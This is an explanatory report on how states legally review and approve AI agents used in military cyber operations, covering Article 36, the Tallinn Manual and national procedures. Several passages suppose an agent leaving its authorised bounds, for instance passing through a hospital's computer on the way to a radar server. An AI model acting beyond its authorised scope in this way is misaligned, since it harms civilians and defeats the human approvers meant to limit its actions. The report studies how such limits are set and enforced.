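# Legal weapons review of AI agents that act in computer networks

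## Weapons reviews, cyber operations and AI agents

A weapons review is a state's legal check, before it uses a new weapon, of whether its forces could use that weapon lawfully. Several states extend these reviews to cyber tools, meaning software used to access, disrupt or damage computer systems. Individual cyber operations need separate permission from a commander, a minister or some other authority. Both procedures developed around software whose developers set its targets and actions before release. An AI agent, by contrast, uses an AI model connected to tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Lawyers disagree about whether such an agent can be approved under these procedures, even for a narrow task.

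Suppose a military unit tells an agent to disable a server in an enemy network that feeds radar pictures to an air-defence post. The unit knows the outer edge of the network and the name of the server, but little about what lies between. The agent has to find its own way by looking for a weakness, getting into one machine, working out what that machine connects to, and moving on. A computer along the path may belong to a hospital. A lawyer has to advise beforehand whether using the agent would be lawful, without a list of the steps it will take. Such a case is plausible. Kraprayoon and Ee report in *When AI runs the operations* that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 pledges to adopt agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption".

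### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires weapons reviews. A state that has joined the Protocol and is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. Some states outside the Protocol, including the United States, conduct reviews as a matter of policy. Means are weapons and the systems that deliver them, and methods are the ways in which forces use them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, interprets "means" broadly enough to include software that helps people pick targets, because it directly affects a force's offensive capability. On that reading, an agent that only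 tells a military unit which server to attack would need a review, as would one that switches the server off.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets a reviewer do more than approve or reject a weapon. Poison is the standard example of a weapon prohibited in all circumstances, but most weapons that raise legal problems are prohibited only in some. Buchan gives the example of incendiary weapons, which he would let an autonomous system use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them, but never against people. In such cases, the state may keep the weapon but must restrict its use.

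A reviewer judges a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every abuse. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that people can misuse almost any weapon. This exception for abuse does not cover an agent that strays into a hospital's computer on its way to the target server, because nobody has misused the agent. Such straying is closer to a failure, and the guide lists failure rates among the facts a reviewer needs, along with the accuracy of the targeting mechanism and how well users can confine the weapon's effects to the target. These facts come from test and evaluation, the measurement of how a system performs, so the lawyer depends on engineers to supply them.

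In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja describe a weapons review as "in effect, legal advice", which a decision-maker considers alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. In their account, a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override every argument for going ahead, but a finding that it is lawful does not oblige anyone to proceed. Under the procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), two military lawyers sign each piece of advice. They may record limits on how forces use the weapon, and they review it again whenever its use or capability changes.

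Those limits can be specific. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions. A finding of "lawful, with conditions" means that the weapon has some expected use that is lawful. It does not guarantee that the weapon is safe or will behave in use as it did in testing, and Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require reviewers to judge efficiency, ethics or cost.

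### Attacks and the rules that govern them

The most important rules here belong to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and several of them apply only to an "attack". Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. If an agent defending a network follows an intruder back out and wrecks the machine the intruder came from, that can therefore be an attack, even if the agent's owners call it defence.

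The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert restatement of the law for cyber operations, counts a cyber operation as violence, even without an explosion, if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Opinions differ on whether mere loss of function is damage. Copying files from a server would not meet this test. In the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reports an expert panel's view that an operation's consequences decide whether it is an attack, so using AI may make no difference.

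Four rules recur from here on. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The radar server is a military objective, but the payroll system of the town's schools is not, even if it is easy to break into and its loss would embarrass the enemy.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the radar program runs on the same physical computer as the town's ambulance dispatch, the attacker must weigh the advantage of disabling the air defence's radar for a few hours against the calls that ambulances will miss. Even if the expected harm is not excessive, the duty to take precautions in attack requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce it, for instance by stopping the radar program and leaving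 the shared computer running.

The fourth rule bans indiscriminate weapons, which are those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano give a cyber example in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025): a tool built to hit a website's users whether or not they are combatants. A lawyer can find such a tool unlawful without knowing where anyone plans to use it.

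### The tool and its use

Weapons law covers whether a tool is unlawful by nature, and targeting law covers whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Buchan illustrates how much targeting law depends on context with the example of a soldier who hears movement in dense woodland. If she fires blindly, she has probably made an indiscriminate attack. If she fires the same rifle while crossing enemy territory, with intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those trees, she probably has not.

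Weapons reviews have traditionally examined the weapon rather than its use. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) that a traditional review does not normally cover the targeting rules, because commanders and users are responsible for how the weapon is used. Harold Koh, then legal adviser at the US State Department, made the same distinction in 2012. He said that US lawyers first ask whether the law of war forbids a weapon as such, and then review each operation that uses it. His remarks appear in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page of the NATO cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) in Tallinn.

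No treaty or custom currently prohibits a specific cyber tool, according to the same page, so an agent would face only the general bans. It would probably comply with them. An operator can clearly direct a competent agent at one named server, and if the operator can also keep the effects from spreading, it would be hard to show that the agent is "indiscriminate by nature". The legal difficulties arise mostly under targeting law.

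The usual division between weapons review and targeting law starts to break down with AI agents. It assumes that a person chooses the target and the weapon goes where that person sent it. An agent's operators name only the end point, and the agent decides which machines to enter on the way, whether a shared computer is military or civilian, and how much of it to switch off. Targeting law makes the attacker responsible for those decisions. Copeland therefore argues that the review of an autonomous weapon should examine whether the system can perform its targeting functions within the targeting rules. Vestner and Borgesano would likewise include those rules in the review of any system that makes targeting assessments by itself. Lawand had already advised reviewers in 2006 to consider context-dependent rules as far as the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow.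 How much of an agent's conduct anyone can foresee depends on how it works.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, now usually a large language model, which developers have trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. On its own, the model only responds with text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding written instructions, tools (a command line, a network scanner, programs that exploit known flaws) and credentials (passwords and keys for particular systems). Ordinary software then runs the model in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and writes an action, such as scanning a range of addresses. The software performs the scan and returns the result as text. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the model reports success or someone stops it.

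Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, divide the workings of an AI agent into perception, cognition, action and learning, and stress that humans still set the broad goals. The term "learning" can mislead, because in many agents the model stays fixed during a job. The agent keeps a growing record of the job, which is enough for it to drop a path that has failed and try another.

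A reviewer therefore examines the agent configuration, which is the model version, instructions, tools, credentials and technical limits that make up one deployed agent. Changing any of these can change what the agent does. For example, the same model can reach a different network if it has different credentials.

The programmers of fixed-target code decide in advance what it looks for and what it does when it finds a match, and a reviewer with the source code can, with enough effort, trace both. An agent makes most of its choices after the legal review, and its model is a very large set of numbers in which nobody can look up a list of targets. Given the same order on different days, an agent may also take different routes, because the network responds differently or because models usually pick their words with some randomness. Test results help, but Buchan worries that a good record which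 nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement".

A human hacker given the same order would also improvise, and no state puts its hackers through a weapons review. But states hold hackers to the law through training, orders and the threat of prosecution. An AI agent cannot be prosecuted, so the assurance these measures give about a person must come from another source for an agent.

Bounded use is use that the approving authority limits in advance to stated networks, targets, actions and times. For example, an agent sent to disable a server in an air-defence network might have permission to touch only addresses inside that network, to disable only that server, to stop programs but not erase disks or copy itself, and to work only between two and four in the morning. If the agent went through a hospital's computer to reach the server, that would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one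 on a system, or of a kind, that the authorisation did not cover.

How well such bounds work depends on how they are enforced. Operators can write them into the agent's instructions, but then the bounds hold only if the agent interprets and follows them correctly. Operators can also build technical limits, such as a filter that drops all traffic to addresses outside the bounds. A defender who runs an agent inside its own network can do much of this because it controls the machines there. An attacker works on someone else's machines and can filter only the traffic that passes through its own equipment.

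Autonomous physical weapons offer a partial precedent for AI agents in networks. The ICRC (2026) notes that forces already use these weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that these constraints are loosening. A closed military network may have almost no civilian users, but an agent reaches it through the internet, which civilians also use.

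### Three views

Lawyers draw three different conclusions about reviewing AI agents. Buchan thinks existing reviews can cover them, as do Vestner and Borgesano, with strict conditions or a refusal where the technology gives too little assurance. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, argues that Article 36 is broad enough for a wide range of military systems. Copeland thinks states should review such a system throughout its life, including while it is in service. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, consider national reviews essential but insufficient, because a procedure for applying existing law cannot settle what the law ought to allow. The ICRC (2025) goes further and recommends new binding rules. These positions differ on four points: what exactly a review clears, and which changes to an agent require a new one; how well fixed-target code,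 the obvious standard of comparison, kept to its targets; how reliably agents stay on target; and who can approve decisions that a machine makes faster than a person can follow.

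## How states review the legality of cyber tools

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds most of the world's governments. Buchan repeats an estimate, from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths in the Australian policy site *The Strategist*, that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The estimate is seven years old and misses any government that reviews weapons without disclosing it. Even twice that number would leave most parties without a known review, and Buchan infers that many of them probably do not meet the obligation.

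Like the United States, Israel has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons, apparently also as a matter of policy. Both have capable military cyber forces, so it matters whether another legal rule requires them to conduct reviews.

### Whether the duty binds every state

A rule of customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty that contains it. Such a rule forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. This is hard to prove for Article 36 because once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show whether states would follow the rule anyway. Lawyers call this problem the Baxter paradox.

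International courts have sometimes avoided the paradox by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat the rule. Supporters of a customary duty to review weapons can point out that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a pact against small explosive projectiles, already contained a duty to review. Costa Rica agreed in a 2023 position paper, reproduced by CCDCOE, that every state must review new weapons, including ransomware and other malware meant for armed conflict.

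The evidence against a customary duty to review weapons looks stronger to date. Fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, which is weak evidence of general practice. The conduct of states outside the treaty carries special weight, and the United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel describes reviews as the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a duty.

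A second possible basis for a duty to review weapons is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC argued in 2019 that the duty follows from this article. Buchan agrees, since a state can hardly keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield without checking them, but he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a check before forces field a weapon and covers only IHL, while Article 36 applies from the first study and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law. The difference in timing may matter little for a cyber tool that a unit writes for one operation and uses within weeks, but it matters more for an AI agent that a state develops over a year and uses repeatedly.

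### What is public

Governments usually conduct reviews in secret and classify the results, and Buchan says this raises doubt about whether the reviews are rigorous or happen at all. The fullest comparison of national procedures is nine years old. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine countries. The United States classifies its records, while Belgium leaves them unclassified but shows them only to people who need to know. Sweden is the most open of the nine, and anyone may ask to see its unclassified documents. Its independent delegation reviews two or three weapons a year.

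Some governments have since begun to discuss their review procedures with each other. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series, where officials described how their countries review autonomous and AI-enabled systems. How many cyber tools states have reviewed, and how many failed, is not public.

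### A cyber review, step by step

The clearest public example of a legal review of a cyber tool concerns an invented weapon. It appears in CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, part of an online collection of hypothetical cases called the Cyber Law Toolkit. Kubo Mačák wrote the scenario's legal analysis.

The review begins with a description of the tool. State A has written malware that copies itself from computer to computer and searches each one for a particular programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment. If the controller is absent, the malware tries to spread through any connected network and then shuts itself down on that computer. If the controller is present, the malware exploits a flaw in it to alter the maintenance process slightly, so that the maintenance machines wreck the equipment they are meant to service.

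The reviewer also needs to know the intended use and the tested effects. State A wants to weaken its enemies' forces in wartime. Its tests in a controlled environment show that the malware significantly but briefly slows every computer it enters. State A expects no physical damage unless the malware finds the controller.

Mačák concludes that the tool is a weapon because it can physically destroy equipment. State A must therefore make sure that any use of it would be lawful, even in peacetime. If State A has joined the Protocol, it must also conduct a formal review. Other tools can be harder to classify. The toolkit's baseline is that any cyber tool capable of an "attack" counts as a weapon, but it notes a dissent from Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who argued in 2019 that code is not a means of warfare and that cyber operations are a method. The distinction matters little for a party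 to the Protocol, since Article 36 also covers methods. It could matter more in the United States, where Boulanin and Verbruggen found no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare.

Because no specific prohibition covers cyber tools, the review moves on to the general bans. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It does not apply here because nobody expects the malware to injure people, but it could in principle apply to other cyber tools. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of an attacker who takes over a person's pacemaker, then stops his heart and revives him several times before killing him.

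The ban on indiscriminate weapons is the hard part of the review. Mačák thinks State A can aim the malware at a military objective, because it damages only equipment that depends on the military controller. Whether State A can limit the malware's effects is less clear, because State A does not fully control where it travels, and it will slow civilian computers along the way. Mačák resolves this by asking whether these side effects alone would amount to attacks on the civilian computers. A slowdown that merely annoys people would not, so the malware is not indiscriminate by nature. If its spread would inevitably cause harm serious enough to count as an attack, the malware would be unlawful.

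The answer depends on what State A counts as an attack. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that also count some harm to data or to the working of computers. A lawyer in one of those countries would want to know how long the slowdown lasts and whether any computer stops working altogether. Tests in a controlled environment may not settle this, because a slowdown that annoys an office worker could lead to a death in an ambulance dispatch room.

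Mačák also looks for a kill switch, a command that immediately stops the malware from spreading. If it works, State A can limit the effects when the malware behaves unexpectedly, which strengthens the case that the weapon is not indiscriminate. His checklist also includes the likelihood that the controller will turn up in a non-military computer.

The scenario ends there, but a real review would normally go on to consider conditions of use. Australia's guide to legal reviews allows a finding that a weapon is "generally lawful", subject to listed considerations about its use. For State A's malware, the reviewer might require operators to test the kill switch before each release, or might prohibit release into networks where civilian factories use the same controller. Such conditions are common, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or types of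 ammunition without them.

Mačák can answer most of these questions because State A can describe exactly what the malware does when it finds the controller and when it does not. A reviewer of the agent sent to disable a radar server would have to rely on the agent's technical limits and test record, which are much weaker evidence of what it will do to the computers it passes through.

### Rule 110 and the commander's lawyer

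Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual covers weapons reviews. Its first part requires every state to ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of war. Its second part repeats the Article 36 duty for parties to the Protocol. The manual's experts disagreed about how much the first part requires. A majority thought that a state need not hold a formal review, because the advice of a legal adviser at the relevant level of command can suffice.

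On this view, a state outside the Protocol could meet its obligations by having a military lawyer look over a tool shortly before a commander uses it. Article 36 does not prescribe a form of review even for parties to the Protocol, and Buchan accepts that a standing committee, a single official or a commander in the field could conduct it if the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise. He doubts that review in the field would work for AI-enabled systems, because a commander and a legal adviser may lack the technical knowledge, may be unable to reach the engineers who have it, and may not know enough about areas such as human rights law. He thinks teams of specialists away from the battlefield may be the only ones who can review these systems accurately.

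Germany's 2021 position paper, also in CCDCOE's collection, sets out the same idea in more detail. It notes that cyber tools usually exploit weaknesses specific to one target, so developing a tool "will often coincide with the planning of a concrete operation". The duty to review weapons may therefore overlap in substance with the duty to take precautions in attack, though the two remain separate, and the operational plan should reflect any legal limits identified in the review. In their Lieber Institute article, Vestner and Borgesano recommend this approach as a model for AI systems.

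The German approach helps with AI agents because the reviewer sees the actual target and can ask whether a hospital shares its network, which nobody can know when reviewing an agent in the abstract. But Germany's argument relies on a tool built for one target. An agent is closer to a general-purpose tool, which a unit uses against a radar server one week and a fuel depot's computers the next. Operational planners rarely have time to test it from scratch, so they would need earlier test results and a way to know whether those results apply to the target network. A review during planning could complement a central review of the agent, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

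### How national procedures differ

Since 2015, Germany has also reviewed new weapons centrally, through a defence ministry steering group that draws on legal, technical and operational staff. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the group normally receives a complete technical description of the weapon, covering its intended use, actual effects, reliability and, where applicable, the risks that remain when forces use it as intended. The group's legal assessment binds the ministry unless overruled.

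Dutch reviewers, by contrast, do not usually consider reliability part of an Article 36 review, because procurement officials already check it for the safety of the troops. They can take it into account if they have the data. This arrangement works for a shell, whose failure to explode endangers the soldiers handling it, but not well for an AI agent, which may reliably keep its own operators safe and still enter civilian computers, creating a legal problem. The Dutch system is strict in other respects. Reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that its product complies with international law, and the defence minister's decision, with its conditions, binds all the armed forces.

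In the United Kingdom, lawyers from the army, navy and air force conduct the reviews at a defence ministry centre for doctrine. The technical experts they consult must confirm the facts in the written advice before the lawyers sign it, and another lawyer then checks it. The ministry can run independent tests to verify a manufacturer's claims, and it can speed up a review for urgent operational needs. British reviewers apply human rights law as well as IHL, and Buchan notes that the UK reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. Under such rules, a government that bought an agent from a foreign company could not replace its own review with a legal opinion from the seller or from an ally that had already bought the agent.

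Published national positions on cyber tools are brief. Australia told the United Nations that a cyber capability could "in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method of warfare and so require a review. Canada also accepts the duty to review, but adds that it does not cover all cyber capabilities and activities. Switzerland has stressed that reviews should prevent or restrict new cyber weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. None of the three countries says where the boundary lies between capabilities that require a review and those that do not. An agent that only maps a network for later use would be a difficult case under all three positions.

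### The American rules

In the United States, each military department runs its own legal reviews, which Defence Department policy has required since 1974, three years before the Protocol. The requirement has more than one source. Boulanin and Verbruggen traced it in 2017 to Directive 5000.01, which governs the purchase of weapons, and Vestner and Borgesano cite Directive 2311.01, which governs the Defence Department's law-of-war programme. The Defence Department also reports to Congress on its legal reviews of cyber weapons.

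The department's general policy is that lawyers review the acquisition of "weapons or weapon systems". Section 16.6 of its Law of War Manual applies this policy to weapons that employ cyber capabilities, and includes the caveat that many cyber capabilities are not weapons. A review of a cyber weapon "likely would assess whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate", which is also the central step in Scenario 10. American reviewers generally ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited class.

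The manual leaves the military departments to specify which cyber capabilities need a review, and their rules have differed. The Army's 1979 regulation, since replaced, covered devices intended to injure, destroy or disable enemy personnel, materiel or property. The Navy's 2011 definition was similar but left out launch and delivery platforms such as ships and aircraft. The Air Force went furthest, with a 2011 instruction that covered legal reviews of both weapons and cyber capabilities. A 2018 instruction defines a cyber capability as any device, program or script intended to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information, systems or networks.

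These definitions would treat an AI agent differently. An agent that feeds false data to a radar server without damaging anything plainly meets the Air Force's definition of a cyber capability. Under the Navy's wording, someone could argue that the agent is only a delivery platform, like a ship, and that the weapon is the program it plants on the server. This argument would be weak, because a ship does not choose its own target.

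American reviewers also have less power than Dutch reviewers over how forces use a weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone. The lawyer can advise commanders to adopt training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but other officials issue them through separate procedures. If approval of an agent depended on keeping it inside certain networks, the reviewer would have to rely on those officials to impose that limit.

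### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

The American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to cyber tools. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in a policy review separate from the legal one.

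The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, has never covered cyber operations. The 2012 version excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The January 2023 revision kept an exclusion for "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency.

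*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 exclusion is the latest published position. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hasty revision might speed up deployment, shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. Such changes would matter for cyber agents only if the new version also ended the exclusion.

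In 2012 the exclusion mostly covered software whose authors had fixed its targets. It now also covers agents that choose which machines to enter and what to do there. These agents are close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A drone that picked out and destroyed radar vehicles by itself could need approval from senior officials under the directive, but an agent that found and disabled the radar's server would not. The agent would still need a legal review if it counted as a weapon. Whether senior officials consider it wise, sufficiently tested or subject to enough human judgement would depend on the separate rules for approving cyber operations.

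## How governments approve cyber operations

A tool that has passed a weapons review still needs operational approval before a government can use it. This approval may cover one operation or a class of them. Whoever gives approval decides whether to use the tool against a particular target at a particular time, and may reject a lawful operation because it would expose an intelligence source or provoke retaliation.

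### What an approver needs to know

Governments do not publish approval files, but a few public documents show part of what goes into them. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, sets a reporting rule for cyber operations. Whether the rule applies depends partly on how officials rate an operation's collateral effects, the intelligence it may gain or lose, the probability of political retaliation, and the probability that someone will detect an operation meant to stay hidden. The retaliation estimate comes from a political and military assessment in the "concept of operations", the main planning document. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), from the National Cyber Force, the British organisation that conducts such operations, describes several approval stages, which cover an operation's feasibility, plan, benefits and risks.

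To judge these things, planners first need basic facts about the operation. Suppose the unit that wants to disable the radar server plans to use an ordinary program, with no AI. The unit's file might name the server and explain what the server does. The unit will get in with a maintenance contractor's stolen password. The program will stop the radar feed for three hours and then restart it, and nothing civilian runs on the server. An operator can end the program early with one command. The enemy will probably discover the theft afterwards, so analysts who have been using the password to read the air-defence post's messages will lose access. The traffic will pass through a rented computer in a neutral country, whose government may object if it finds out.

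An approver can ask for changes to the plan in a file like that. She might cut the three hours to one, or wait until the analysts have another way in. Her decision is meaningful because the program will do roughly what the file describes. Engineers can test the program on a copy of the server, so the main remaining doubt is whether the copy matches the real network. The National Cyber Force (NCF) reduces that doubt through reconnaissance before and during operations.

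If an AI agent carried out the operation, planners could still specify the target, the operating hours and the command that stops the agent. They could not specify the access path in advance, and the estimates of collateral effects, detection and problems in third countries all depend on that path. The approval file would instead have to list where the agent may go, and the approver, like a weapons reviewer, would have to rely on limits and test results. The approver could ask to approve each step as the agent proposes it, if a person could keep up with the agent.

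### Delegated authority in the United States

The White House used to make more of these decisions itself. A directive that President Obama signed in 2012, and that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. According to the Defence Department, Trump delegated additional authority over certain military cyber operations to the defence secretary that year.

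Congress removed another obstacle at about the same time. American law requires the president to make a written finding before a covert action, but it exempts traditional military activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), clandestine military operations in cyberspace now count as traditional military activities, and the defence secretary's authority extends to operations short of hostilities or in places where there are none. The military can therefore secretly enter and disrupt a foreign network in peacetime without a presidential finding.

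Both later administrations moved to review NSPM-13. Under President Biden, officials began an interagency review of powers that, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, let the military act without White House approval. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cites four people familiar with plans to re-examine the memorandum. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell exactly what either review changed, and no new version appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

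Commanders want more cyber operations than they can get. In *Pentagon cyber chief*, Otto (2026) quotes Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, as saying that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have." She wants cyber tools both for open fighting and as options "below the level of armed conflict". AI is one way to close the gap. In her written testimony to Congress in April, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), she expected AI to automate work in "lower risk areas" so that skilled operators could concentrate on the hardest tasks. Her office supervises cyber policy but does not command operations, so although she is responsible for policy on AI agents, she would not normally approve a particular use of one.

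Since August 2026, the US has also had a route for approving cyber operations outside the military. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) announces a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under one executive director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) reports that approved private firms may conduct surveillance and "cyber effects operations", which disrupt or destroy a target's systems. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* notes that the government must give express written approval before any effects operation, and compares the process to the one under NSPM-13.

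### What Congress learns

Congress does not approve individual military cyber operations, but Section 395 requires the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation is sensitive if the armed forces conduct it, they intend a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and officials rate at least one of the listed risks as medium or high. The secretary can also treat an operation as sensitive if it does not meet the risk test. Both offensive and defensive operations can qualify.

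The risk test covers operations that are estimated to have medium or high collateral effects and operations that turn out to have them. If planners rated the radar operation as low-risk and the agent then disabled a hospital's computer on the way, the secretary would still have to notify the committees, provided that somebody noticed the damage.

Section 396, in the same title of the U.S. Code, covers cyber tools. Each quarter the secretary must send the committees the aggregated results of the military departments' legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". The secretary must also notify them within 48 hours when forces use an approved capability as a weapon, and immediately if someone discloses a covered capability without authorisation. Unlike section 395, this section applies in an acknowledged war as well as in peacetime. Because the quarterly results are aggregated,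 the secretary need not show the committees the test data behind any one review.

Both sections exempt covert actions, along with training exercises that all the affected countries have agreed to. Congress last amended section 395 in 2021 and section 396 in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to either section among the provisions it covers.

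Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also requires the secretary of defense to brief the congressional defense committees every quarter on any military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. Congress therefore learns of nearly everything the military does in networks, though up to three months late.

The rules cover third countries less fully. Before the secretary authorises a military information operation meant to affect a country, the American chief of mission there, usually the ambassador, must know about it, according to PolicyRisk's *Notifications Relating to Military Operations in the Information Environment*. Because this duty depends on what the planners intend, an ambassador would have no warning if an agent chose a route through a university computer in a country that nobody had planned to affect.

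### Ministers and warrants in the United Kingdom

Ministers are more directly involved in British approval. The NCF combines staff from the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, and the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for it. Ministers approve its activities, and its operations need warrants or authorisations where intelligence and surveillance laws apply. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a secretary of state to authorise acts abroad for which a British official could otherwise be liable at home. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must also approve a warrant to interfere with equipment, except in urgent cases. Legal advice on domestic and international law informs each decision, and IHL becomes relevant in an armed conflict.

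The UK's National Cyber Force (NCF) plans operations in four stages. Staff first define the objectives and resources, then develop the intelligence, the technical tools and a risk assessment. They finalise the authorisations only in the third stage, when they deploy the tool, and in the fourth they measure the effect. The NCF also studies proposals that never went ahead. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the work, but the NCF describes no reporting deadline like the 48-hour one in the United States.

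In its statement, the NCF promises accountable, precise and calibrated operations and says it designs capabilities to be "predictable and controllable". An agent inside a strong technical boundary might be controllable, but it would be harder to call predictable because it picks its own route. A British approver who took the principle seriously would therefore have reason to refuse or severely restrict an agent, whether or not the law required a weapons review.

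This is more pressing because the NCF generally develops reusable "blocks of capability" and adapts them as little as possible for each target, since there is rarely time to start from nothing. An agent would suit this method well, and each approver would depend on what earlier users had learned about its behaviour.

This description comes entirely from the government, and nobody outside government can check it against a real file. In *Licence to Operate*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Riam Kim-Mcleod argues that Britain should be much more open about how it conducts these operations. Most governments disclose less than Britain does.

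### An independent commission in Japan

Japan's 2025 active cyber defence law provides for the police to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, and for the Self-Defence Forces to do so in the case of sophisticated foreign attacks. Both normally need prior approval from an independent commission, which puts the decision partly outside the government's chain of command. They may inform the commission afterwards only if there is no time to ask first.

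This design lets an outside commission block an operation before it starts, which neither the American committees nor the British parliamentary committee can do. It suits a request about one known server. But attackers often work through hijacked computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, and an agent told to trace an attack back to its source might need to enter several of them in a row. The commission could approve a list of servers in advance, but the agent would be most useful when nobody yet knows which servers to list.

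### Operations that never reach a weapons review

In an armed conflict, the two procedures overlap. A commander who approves an attack has to apply targeting law, and a state that takes Article 36 seriously will already have reviewed the tool. Outside armed conflict, operational approval often stands alone. The wording of the two American notification rules shows how quickly the link to weapons reviews disappears. Suppose that different people use the same agent for different jobs:

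| Operation | Notice within 48 hours under section 395 | Notice within 48 hours under section 396 |
|---|---|---|
| The military disables the radar server in an acknowledged war | No | Yes, if the agent has approval as a weapon |
| The military disables the server in peacetime | Yes, if officials rate a listed risk as medium or high | Yes, if this is use of an approved weapon |
| The military copies the server's files in peacetime | Doubtful, as copying may not be a "cyber effect" | No |
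| The military removes an intruder's program from its own network | Probably not | No |
| A company disables a criminal gang's server under the August 2026 programme | No | No |

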